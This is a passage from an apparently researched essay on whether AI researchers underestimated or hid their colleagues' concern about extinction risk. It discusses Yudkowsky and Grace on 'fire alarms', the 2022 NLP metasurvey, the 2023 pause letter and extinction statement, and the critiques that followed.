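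In the essay, Yudkowsky also recounts one conference panel from before 2023. Most of the panelists, all famous AI researchers, agreed that AGI was very far off, while two "stayed quiet and let others take the microphone". Yudkowsky then asked the panel for the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two panelists answered, much more tentatively than before. They named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the earlier confidence had been "socially desirable verbal behavior".

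He may have been right, but the other two may also have stayed silent because they disagreed and didn't want to say so, or because they had nothing to add. The panel was also discussing when AGI would come rather than whether it would be dangerous, and a researcher can be privately unsure about the timing without worrying about the danger.

Yudkowsky also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *occupation* within 121 years, but a 50% chance that they would outperform humans at every *task* within 44. He thought the gap showed that people were giving socially acceptable numbers for something they couldn't estimate. A reader of the essay offered a more mundane explanation. The respondents who were asked about occupations had first given dates for a series of individual jobs, and may have chosen a later date for all occupations to be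 consistent with those answers.

If no alarm will ever ring, waiting for one amounts to deciding not to act. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes a passage saying that people who wait will at best act too late to help much, and in the average case will act only when it is essentially over.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agreed "forcefully" with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but not with its fire alarm argument. She accepted that people act less on a danger when others are watching, but thought that this slows a group down rather than paralyzing it, and that "fire alarms" in Yudkowsky's sense are rare even for fires.

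People often stay put when a real fire alarm sounds. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in their seats while a smoke alarm sounded. The psychologist who ran it told Grace that it was a genuine experiment but that he never wrote it up. In a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all ten people who died had been in the restaurant. Some customers there had reportedly wanted to finish their meals, though Grace wasn't sure that this explained the deaths. If people sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one can't be certain that the others think it is time to leave, so the alarm has not produced common knowledge.

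Grace also doubted that the students in the smoke had been ashamed of looking afraid. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who overheard someone having a seizure were slower to help if they believed others could hear it too, even though those others couldn't see what they did. Grace also finds it hard to wear a cape in public, to be the first to dance or to correct a professor's equation, though none of these makes anyone look frightened. One of her alternative explanations is that leaving a group amounts to asking it to follow, which is humiliating if nobody does. Saying "I'm going outside because I'm unreasonably cautious" should make leaving harder if people are ashamed of fear, and easier if they are afraid of seeming to give orders. Grace's intuition was that it would make leaving easier. She added that the students who stayed were correct, since there was no fire.

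Grace thinks groups that respond to a danger usually do so by talking about it. One person asks casually whether anyone smells something, another sniffs and frowns, and a third goes to look. Each remark makes a slightly more worried one possible, or someone makes a joke and the group drops the subject. Concern about the ozone layer and about early genetic engineering grew in roughly this way, from a few worried scientists to official action, with no single moment when everyone agreed. An alarm can help such a conversation progress, but Grace listed many other things that can help in some of the same ways.

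| What gets people to act | In a fire | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that doesn't depend on one's own judgment | Pointing to the alarm rather than to one's own sense of smell | Citing a survey of researchers, or a surprising new system |
| An authority | Campus police who make students leave the dormitory | Someone in a company with the power to halt a project |
| Another reason to act | A frail mother who insists on going outside | Prestige, or good parties, for people who work on the problem |
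| A promise made in advance | "If the alarm goes off, I'll leave" | Naming beforehand the result that would change one's mind |
| Someone who goes first | One person walks out | One researcher keeps worrying in public |

None of these has to reach everyone at once, which is Grace's main disagreement with Yudkowsky. Events in the two years after her reply gave both of them some support. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, a short explainer, notes that AI passed one proposed milestone after another, including chess, Go and the Turing test, without most people concluding that AGI was imminent, much as Yudkowsky had predicted. Yet a few months with ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 led Bengio to give a public estimate of 5 to 20 years. In the autumn of 2023 he guessed that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to extinction risk had gone from 0.1 percent to perhaps 5 percent.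 He laughed as he gave these figures, which are not measurements, but they describe attention spreading to some researchers without reaching most of them.

Grace doubted that any technical result could serve as an alarm for everybody, because each one worries some people and leaves others unmoved. News about who is worried seemed more promising to her. She thought Hawking's statement that AI was a problem was arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, because someone else had taken responsibility for the judgment. She also pointed out that people build fire alarms, so anyone who thinks AI needs one could try to make it. More modestly, she suggested talking in smaller groups, because five people can establish that a worry isn't embarrassing far more easily than five hundred can. The organizer of a meeting might have everyone discuss the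 question in pairs before anyone has to speak to the whole room.

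## The 2022 survey that asked language researchers to guess each other's views

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months after Gates's interviews and about half a year before ChatGPT. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of 32 contested statements and then guessed how many of their colleagues did. The guesses make it a metasurvey, and a rare direct test of whether AI researchers misjudged one another's views before the public letters of 2023.

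Michael and colleagues ran the survey out of a general concern about how researchers learn what their field thinks. Researchers pick this up from invited talks, panels and social media, where prominent and controversial people get disproportionate attention. The team worried that early-career researchers might avoid a topic they thought important because they believed the field didn't value it.

### A method from philosophy

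Bourget and Chalmers had already tried the method on fellow philosophers. In *The Philosophical Metasurvey* (2009), they asked colleagues to predict how faculty at 99 leading departments would answer 30 philosophical questions, while surveying those faculty on the same questions. They suspected that the received wisdom in a field reflects "what most people think most people think" rather than what most people think.

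Bourget and Chalmers reported in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that 216 of the philosophy faculty surveyed predicted their peers' answers, and that on many questions their average prediction was off by 20 percentage points or more. They expected 68 percent of their peers to call aesthetic value subjective, but 45 percent did. They got the leading view wrong on four questions, and on sixteen others they identified it but underestimated its support. Hardly anyone's career depends on their view of aesthetic value, so members of a profession can evidently misjudge each other's views even when no one is afraid to speak.

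Michael and colleagues made guessing easier by asking the language researchers to choose one of five bands (0–20 percent, 20–40 percent and so on) instead of giving exact percentages, as the philosophers had to. The team counted each band as its midpoint, so a guess of 20–40 percent became 30 whether the respondent had 21 or 39 in mind. For their own views, respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. They could also decline to take a side, but there was no neutral option.

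The team received 480 completed surveys. Of these, 327 came from its target group, people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. That group had about 6,323 people, so roughly 5 percent responded. The sample was far from random. Fifty-eight percent of respondents lived in the United States, compared with 35 percent of members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional society. Only 8 percent lived in Asia or the Pacific, compared with 26 percent of members. About three-quarters followed NLP on Twitter, and 37 percent had heard about the survey there.

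A skewed sample also makes it harder to judge how well respondents in a metasurvey guessed each other's views. Respondents were guessing the views of all 6,323 eligible authors, but the team could check the guesses only against the 327 who replied. If those 327 were more worried about AI than the rest, a guess that matched their answers was too high for the whole group. Michael and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their questions on industry, since 73 percent of respondents worked in academia and may have imagined a field with more industry researchers than the sample had.

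### What they thought about general AI, and what they thought others thought

The percentages below count weak agreement as agreement and leave out people who took no side.

| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
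| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| NLP research will have a positive impact on the world in future | 71% | 87% |

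Language researchers were divided over AGI, and on average they guessed that they were. Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers had "a good sense that this is a controversial issue". On catastrophe, the average guess was one percentage point too high. If many researchers had hidden their worry from one another, the guess should have been well below the true figure. This is the best evidence from before ChatGPT that AI researchers, at least those who work on language, did not greatly underestimate their colleagues' concern.

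The match is less impressive than it looks, because both AGI figures were close to the middle, where people who don't know tend to guess. A respondent who knew nothing about the field and always picked 40–60 percent would have been off by only 8 points on the first statement and 7 on the second.

The catastrophe statement is a better test because respondents had to realize that most colleagues would reject it. They did, but their average guess probably came within a point of actual agreement partly by luck. No statement in the survey got an average guess below 35 percent, although actual agreement went as low as 17 percent. Nine statements got average guesses between 35 and 38 percent, and actual agreement with those nine ranged from 30 to 51 percent. Respondents seem to have guessed in the high thirties for anything they considered a minority view, and actual agreement with the catastrophe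 statement happened to be in that range.

The average guess can also be accurate when many individual guesses are not. Respondents guessed on average that 35 percent of their colleagues wanted governments to regulate NLP, which was fairly close to the actual 41 percent, yet almost a third of them chose the lowest band, 0–20 percent. Greater confidence did not mean greater accuracy either. Michael and colleagues found that the few respondents who were completely confident in their guesses were off by an average of 20.9 points across the survey, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident.

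The guesses of worried researchers matter most for explaining silence. Suppose, to use invented numbers for each group's guesses, that the 36 percent who thought catastrophe plausible guessed on average that 25 percent of the field agreed with them, and everyone else guessed 44 percent. The overall average would be 37 percent, as the team found, and the worried researchers would have underestimated how many others shared their view. But the average would also be 37 percent if the worried researchers had guessed 50 percent and everyone else 30 percent. Published averages for the whole sample can't distinguish the two cases.

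Researchers can also stay silent when they judge their colleagues' views correctly. A researcher who thought catastrophe plausible and judged the field correctly would have known that colleagues who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by almost two to one. According to the spiral of silence theory, knowing this is enough to make people less willing to speak. Showing these researchers the real figures would not have helped, because their estimates were already about right.

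The guesses also date from mid-2022, before ChatGPT gave researchers a strong reason to change their minds. In the model of Gavrilets and colleagues, beliefs about other people's opinions lag behind when those opinions shift. A new gap between what researchers thought and what they believed their colleagues thought could therefore have opened by the time Hendrycks spoke to the *New York Times* in May 2023.

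### What the 36 percent were worried about

Respondents could agree that AGI should be a priority without being afraid of it, since the statement mentions benefits as well as risks. The catastrophe statement is more directly about concern over risk, but it drew a lot of criticism from respondents. Some thought it ridiculous that AI could cause a nuclear war, because nobody would hand it the "big red button". Others thought an AI system supplying one minor indicator could cause a war by making a mistake at a tense enough moment. A few objected that AI systems don't make decisions at all, because people choose the data, the design and the use.

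Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been milder than all-out nuclear war, so Michael and colleagues think 36 percent understates how many were seriously concerned about harm from AI. But the word "plausible" may make the figure overstate concern. In the comments on *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by a member of the team, one reader pointed out that the word might mean a chance of 1 percent or more to some people and merely "not completely impossible" to others. The 36 percent also includes respondents who only just leaned toward agreeing, because they were told to choose "weakly agree".

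Among respondents who expected NLP research to do good in future, 32 percent thought catastrophe plausible, compared with 60 percent of those who did not. Women (46 percent) and people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in the field (53 percent) were more likely than average to think so. The team also analyzed which opinions tended to go together, and one cluster combined the views that catastrophe is plausible, that most NLP research is scientifically dubious, and that much work on explaining models is on the wrong track. Some of the 36 percent who thought catastrophe plausible may therefore have been more afraid of unreliable software being used where failures are dangerous than of machines smarter than people.

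The survey shows that language researchers judged fairly well how many colleagues would accept one vague statement about disaster. It did not measure belief in extinction risk. A nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity and leave the rest alive, and a respondent could accept the statement for fear of an accidental missile launch while thinking superintelligence was a fantasy. The survey did not ask researchers to estimate how many colleagues feared human extinction, and they might have misjudged that number.

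The survey also did not record whether respondents who thought catastrophe plausible had ever told a colleague so, or what they expected to happen if they did. The survey's answers were anonymous, which makes them decent evidence of private concern, although Michael and colleagues warn that people may use even anonymous answers to signal which camp they belong to.

### When the minority is loud

Respondents misjudged each other's views most on scaling, meaning the use of more data and computing power to improve existing methods. They thought close to half the field believed scaling could solve practically any important problem, but only about one in six did.

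Michael and colleagues suggest that the popular debate about scaling did not reflect what the field thought. Companies had recently announced a series of ever larger language models, which gave people who expected great things of them plenty to discuss. Skeptics had less occasion to state their views, so someone who heard the case for scaling every week could easily think that half the field supported it.

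Ignorance could also explain part of the error. People with no idea would guess about 47 percent, and the guesses varied widely. But respondents had realized that the catastrophe statement was unpopular, and the scaling statement is at least as extreme. Something must have made scaling look more popular than other bold claims, plausibly how vocal its supporters were.

Few respondents held the view about scaling, but as a group they overestimated how many did. This is the reverse of hidden concern, which people underestimate. In both cases the majority thinks it is smaller than it is, but publishing the true numbers has opposite effects. It encourages people who share a rarely voiced worry, while people who share an often voiced one learn that they have fewer allies than they thought.

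In the public argument about AI risk, the worried side had Yudkowsky, Musk and Hawking, who got far more attention than a typical NLP researcher. If respondents had judged the field by such people, they would have overestimated its concern. Another result in the survey hints at this. Respondents expected 29 percent of the field to doubt that NLP research would do good in future, but only 13 percent did, which made Michael and colleagues wonder whether pessimists were too prominent in public. (Guesses that leaned toward 50 percent would produce the same gap.) Of the survey's four statements about AGI and major risks, respondents clearly underestimated support only for the one about a change as big as the Industrial Revolution, and people can expect such a change without being worried about it.

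One reader of *Survey of NLP Researchers* admitted to having expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or think it could be catastrophic. This is a single comment, but it suggests that people outside the field who worried about AI may have thought the field more complacent than its own members did.

### Knowing that the field knows

Michael and colleagues hoped that publishing the results would turn mutual knowledge into something closer to common knowledge, in the terms used for the spareribs puzzle. The field already knew that AGI was controversial, they wrote, and now "we can know that we know that it's controversial." They advised people writing for a broad NLP audience not to treat it as obvious either that AGI is coming soon or that the idea is meaningless.

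Publishing the figures could help a researcher who wanted to raise the subject, since a colleague who called it fringe would be contradicting 58 percent of the sample. But it also confirmed that most respondents disagreed with those who were worried about catastrophe. Publication could have these effects only on people who saw the figures and expected others to have seen them. The figures reached people outside the field through a Stanford report on AI trends and then the press. Futurism called them "a fascinating glimpse into the collective mind of the AI industry", though only 22 percent of the respondents worked in industry.

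### Other attempts

Others have tried something similar on a smaller scale. Grace (2016), in *Metasurvey*, invited readers of the AI Impacts blog to guess the median answers that machine learning researchers would give to a survey about the future of AI. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* did the same for a poll of people working on long-term AI issues, 44 of whom had replied. Both exercises were open to any reader, so they are weak evidence of what researchers believe their colleagues think.

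The closest successor, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), surveyed about 125 people already working on AI alignment about their own views and those of their community. The researchers accurately predicted which lines of research their peers found promising, but they misjudged their peers' views on when AGI would arrive. Most did not expect AGI within five years, yet they thought their peers generally did. As with scaling, they overestimated how common the more dramatic view was. The main findings do not include a comparison of views on extinction.

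Later surveys of AI experts, such as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), have focused on what the experts themselves believe and why. A search up to December 2026 found no later survey that asked AI researchers to predict their colleagues' views on catastrophic or extinction risk, so the guess of 37 percent, made by 327 language researchers before ChatGPT existed, appears to be the only such estimate.

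## The pause letter and the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023

In the spring of 2023, two nonprofits tried to build the kind of fire alarm for AI that Grace thought people could make. Their attempts came two months apart. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the Puerto Rico meeting, called for a specific remedy, while the Center for AI Safety deliberately proposed none.

### The pause letter

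The Future of Life Institute dated its letter March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and newspapers reported it a week later. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, because the laboratories were in "an out-of-control race" to build machines that not even their creators could understand. The institute added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

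On the day the letter became news, Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Bengio also signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. A year later, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) put the total at more than 30,000.

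No moratorium followed the letter, and much of the argument about it was over the proposed pause. Some critics thought a pause impossible or unwise, and others thought the institute was worried about the wrong dangers. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) notes that no executives of the major AI companies supported the letter, and that Musk was soon reported to be backing his own ChatGPT competitor.

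An OpenAI or Google employee who didn't sign the pause letter may have been afraid of their boss, but may just as well have thought a pause was a bad idea. When a letter combines a worry with a remedy, readers can infer little from a missing signature about whether that person was worried. In this case, they couldn't infer much from the signatures either.

### Why experts signed a letter they disagreed with

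Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signers why they signed. The two MIT students sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signers whose addresses they could find and to nearly all the early signers connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signers, ranging from retired professors to chief executives. They wrote the paper for a course and admit to "unabashed sampling bias", since everyone who answered had signed and was willing to talk about it. The interviewees did, however, read and approve what the students wrote about them.

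Almost none of these signers had much hope that the letter would lead to a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". One signer had not read the whole letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong, but saw that its main signers gave it "a potential for public impact".

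A large majority did not share the institute's fear of an apocalypse either. They talked about misinformation, phishing, lost jobs, weapons and the power of a few companies. Vardi wouldn't say whether doomsday was coming and wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger". James Koppel, a programming researcher, was one of the few whose main worry was extinction. He argued that even a 1 percent chance of it was enough reason not to build more powerful systems.

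They all believed that AI was moving too fast and that somebody should say so in public. Some hoped to reach regulators. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan doubted that companies would pause, partly because none of them trusted the others to do the same. If he was right, the companies had a coordination problem much like that of the ten researchers waiting for one another to speak.

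A colleague who assumed every signer feared extinction would therefore have overestimated how many did, perhaps by a lot. Most of the worries signers described weren't taboo either, since newspapers were full of stories about chatbots spreading falsehoods and taking jobs. The interviews give little support to the idea that the letter let experts voice a fear they had long suppressed, although the students' questionnaire didn't ask whether anyone had kept quiet before.

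### Twenty-two words

Krueger told the Canadian committee that he had initiated the second statement. The Center for AI Safety published it on May 30, 2023, with the names of more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. The signers said in one sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war.

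In the preamble, the Center for AI Safety said that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to "open up discussion". It also hoped to create common knowledge of "the growing number of experts and public figures" who take those risks seriously. If the number was growing, some of the concern was new rather than previously hidden. Hendrycks emphasized the hidden concern when he spoke to Roose, calling the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private.

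He also said the statement contained no remedy because the Center wanted to unite experts who disagreed about what exactly might go wrong and how to prevent it. A "menu of 30 potential interventions", he said, would have diluted the message.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Organizer | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Make reducing extinction risk a global priority |
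| Signers when it became news | More than 1,100 | More than 350 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | All three signed |

The organizers first showed the text to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached several major laboratories, where some employees signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the staff verified signers by email or through personal contact. They also set a standard for whose names they would publish, because they thought a select list would carry more authority. Such a list can show that important people are worried, but not what share of the field agrees with them.

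The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell and Norvig also signed, as did professors at Chinese universities and Ilya Sutskever, who had helped develop every version of GPT up to then. Another signer was Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning and was among the pause letter signers the MIT students had interviewed. The Center also recruited people from outside AI, such as climate scientists and a former president of Estonia. Meta's leaders did not sign, including LeCun, who ran its AI research.

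### How well the design suited its purpose

The *New York Times*, the BBC, CNN and Fox News all covered the extinction statement, and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared it online. A researcher who saw it could safely assume that colleagues had seen it too, which common knowledge requires.

The statement was also fairly safe to sign. The Center collected names in private and published hundreds at once, so nobody had to go public alone. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had further protection, since a manager could hardly punish them for signing the same sentence as their chief executive. Researchers at Meta lacked that protection, so those who didn't sign could have been afraid to or could have disagreed with the statement.

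The names were less surprising than Hendrycks's term "coming-out" suggests. Russell had been raising the subject since 1995, Bengio had signed the pause letter in March, and Hinton had left Google at the start of May to speak freely. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The term better fits less famous signers and perhaps people like Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, whose boss, Satya Nadella, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving.

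Even prominent researchers could misjudge each other. Soon after the pause letter, LeCun told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Facebook that he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI had any significant probability of killing everyone. LeCun had shared a Turing Award with both men. The extinction statement, with their names at the top, gave him strong reason to reconsider. But one researcher's mistake doesn't establish the field-wide misconception that Hendrycks described. The language researchers surveyed in 2022 had guessed that 37 percent of their peers thought an AI catastrophe plausible, which is far more than "a handful of doomers", though the question was not about extinction.

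The one-sentence statement was too short to show what its signers wanted. Altman and Krueger could both sign it, though Altman was calling for licenses while building more powerful systems, and Krueger now wants governments to slow or pause AI development internationally.

Some supporters also read too much into it. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the statement showed it was "common knowledge" and "commonly accepted" that the threats were real. The statement made it common knowledge that several hundred people took the threat seriously. It did not show that the field as a whole accepted it, and critics began to say so within a day.

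### The charge of hype

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. DAIR studies the harm AI is already doing. In the same article, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to people shouting "hold me back!" in a fight they don't mean to have, though he conceded that most of the signers meant well. The columnist Brian Merchant had already argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing.

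Other critics suspected that the executives wanted regulation that would protect them from competitors. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz recalled that social media companies had asked for rules and then got a say in writing them. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, told VentureBeat that talk of extinction helped companies claim that they should be the ones to make the rules. He pointed out that OpenAI was calling for licenses in the United States while threatening to leave the European Union if it was "overregulated" there. In the autumn LeCun accused the heads of leading AI companies of "fear-mongering" and warned that if they succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI".

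Bengio replied in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) that LeCun couldn't know there was no danger, because "nobody knows". He shared the worry about concentrated power, which he ranked second after extinction, and wanted governments to listen to independent voices as well as companies. LeCun thought Bengio and Hinton were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to lock up AI research, but he did not accuse either of them of hype.

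The marketing theory also fits poorly with how the rest of the industry behaved. If predicting doom were good for sales, other companies that profit from AI should have done it too, but like Nadella, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia all played the danger down. Altman's 2015 warning also came before OpenAI had anything to sell. Commercial motives may still have played a part in 2023, and an executive can sincerely fear a technology while seeing an advantage in being known for it.

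Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, told VentureBeat that both sides have financial incentives. Organizations that warn of extinction raise money by convincing donors that the danger is real, he said, though he didn't question their sincerity. Researchers like him are funded by governments and companies, which they have to convince that better AI will bring benefits.

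The statement was meant to reveal what experts think. The executives who signed it helped to put it on front pages, but readers could most easily discount their names because they had companies to promote. Without them, the signatories still included Bengio, Russell, Barto and Hinton, who had just quit his job at Google.

### The charge of distraction

Other critics mainly objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from AI's present harms. Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, compared the constant talk of extinction to a cyberattack that floods a website with traffic until nobody else can get through. Emily Bender, a linguist, called it a distraction from harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labor exploitation. An editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

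Some of these critics had risked more than people who signed a statement that their own chief executives supported. Meredith Whittaker, whom Google pushed out in 2019, called Hinton's warnings an "autumn-years redemption tour". She complained that he hadn't supported Gebru and Margaret Mitchell when they, much earlier in their careers than he was, took risks to oppose what the companies were doing.

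Hendrycks answered that focusing only on present harms would be reckless, and so would ignoring them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of the disagreement with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or".

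This is good evidence of what the public worries about after reading headlines. But Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, had a different complaint. He told VentureBeat in 2023 that worry is "in infinite supply", while research funding and attention are limited. The experiments measured worry, not the resources he said were limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the result as evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leaves open whether warnings of extinction shift funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

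News coverage offers a partial test of the claim about attention. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish articles about AI increased significantly from January 2023. Articles about short-term risks increased the most, and those about long-term risks increased more modestly. Most articles did not center on an argument about risk. In Sweden, at least, present harms still got attention, though they might have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

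### Two silent groups

The objection most relevant to Hendrycks's claim came from researchers who thought the statement made a minority view look like a consensus. Sara Hooker, who led the nonprofit Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat that the public discussion treated extinction risk "as if it's the dominant view of this technology", but that it had been a "fringe topic" at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference, in early May 2023. Dietterich said that most researchers outside deep learning, the branch of AI behind ChatGPT, thought industry and the press were "wildly over-reacting" to the fluency of chatbots.

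In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) relayed a similar claim from the Stanford language researcher Chris Manning, who said the field had "a large, quiet majority" that was busy building useful software and did not share the views of "the loud AI Safety crowd". In June, at an event that Fortune (2023) covered, LeCun dismissed the idea of a grave threat to humanity as "preposterously ridiculous". He also wrote on Facebook of a "heretofore silent majority of AI scientists and engineers" who did not believe in extinction scenarios or thought people could keep AI safe, and urged them to speak up.

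Each side claimed to have silent supporters. The two claims could both be true, because Hendrycks had spoken of "many people", not a majority. If a third of a field were privately worried, that would be many people, but the unworried would still outnumber them two to one.

The few researchers who talked about existential threats at the May conference also told Hooker that they "felt marginalized because they were in the minority". This supports the account of a taboo and is close to what Noelle-Neumann's theory predicts. But according to Hooker, they really were in the minority, so accurate figures wouldn't have comforted them. A list of famous people who agreed with them might have, since it would have shown them that they had prominent allies even if most of the field remained unconvinced. Hooker was herself a critic of the warnings, and her account is an impression from one conference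 rather than a count.

After the statement, some of the pressure may have reversed. Jernite said that so much attention to extinction "insidiously puts social pressure" on researchers who work on other risks. He found it "tempting" to draft a counter-letter but preferred to get on with his work, because "you can't [push back] every five minutes". As his decision illustrates, people who think humanity is in danger have a stronger reason to organize a letter than people who think the danger is imaginary. The number of names on one side's letter is therefore weak evidence of the relative size of the two groups.

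### What the statement changed

The statement came at the end of six months in which a good deal else had happened.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| March 29 | Newspapers report the pause letter |
| May 1 | The *New York Times* reports that Hinton has left Google |
| Early May | Extinction risk is still a "fringe topic" at a major conference, according to Hooker |
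| May 16 | Altman tells the US Senate that AI could "go quite wrong" |
| May 30 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably changed more minds than either letter. Bengio, for example, dated his change of heart to ChatGPT. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT caused excitement about AI, and that this excitement then made people worry. It offers this as a simpler explanation than the claim that talk of extinction drove investment and excitement. The rise in Swedish coverage began before either letter, which fits this order.

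The new systems, however, are a poor explanation for why so many more people at the leading laboratories signed the May statement than the March letter, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both out before the letter. The most likely reason is that the statement proposed no remedy, since employees can more easily endorse a general warning than call for a halt to their employer's main project. Hinton's resignation may also have helped. It gave the organizers a famous signer whom nobody could accuse of promoting a product, and he was one of the first people they approached. The effect of his resignation therefore cannot be fully separated from that of the statement.

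Governments had also begun to pay attention before May 30. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier that month, and the White House had called for work on existential risk in a research plan published a week before the statement. Sunak had already been talking to AI companies about safety when he responded to the statement. In November he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

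The clearest sign that the statement affected a researcher comes from a skeptic, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group. A week after the statement, he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". But he respected Bengio and Hinton, who had signed, and felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind", so he arranged to speak with people who might explain the danger to him and promised to report back. This was the discussion the Center had hoped to open. Ng took the signatures as evidence that there might be something to worry about, but he was not revealing a worry he had hidden. By early November he was saying that big technology companies exaggerated the risk to squash competitors who release their models openly.

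By then, researchers including LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Ng were arguing about AI risk on social media and in the press, and a young researcher could no longer think that serious people never discussed it. It is unknown whether young researchers' picture of the field became more accurate, because nobody asked AI researchers to estimate their colleagues' concern both before and after the statement. Surveys of researchers' own beliefs give different estimates of how much concern grew. Krueger calls 2023 a "watershed moment", but also says that ChatGPT made AI companies so powerful that they became harder to regulate.

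### How company leaders talked afterwards

The executives who signed the extinction statement later sounded more optimistic in public. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't expect humanity to die out and thought the future would be great. His 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. In October 2024 Amodei published a long essay on how well things could go with AI, partly to counter his reputation as a doomer.

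The change is clearest in Altman's Senate testimony. In May 2023 he proposed a federal agency to license powerful AI models, his "number one" recommendation for making AI safe (GigaLaw, *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*). In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Fortune (2025) called this "worlds away" from his earlier testimony, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw a "notable shift in posture" among some industry leaders, including Altman.

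Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, accused Altman of acting as if AI posed no major downside risks at all. This is slightly overstated, since Altman said in the written testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee that AGI would create "new risk areas" and would not reach its full potential unless it was safe. But this is mild language from someone who had compared the danger to nuclear war two years before. He also wrote that he was confident AGI would arrive during President Trump's time in office, so a belief that the technology was far away doesn't explain the change.

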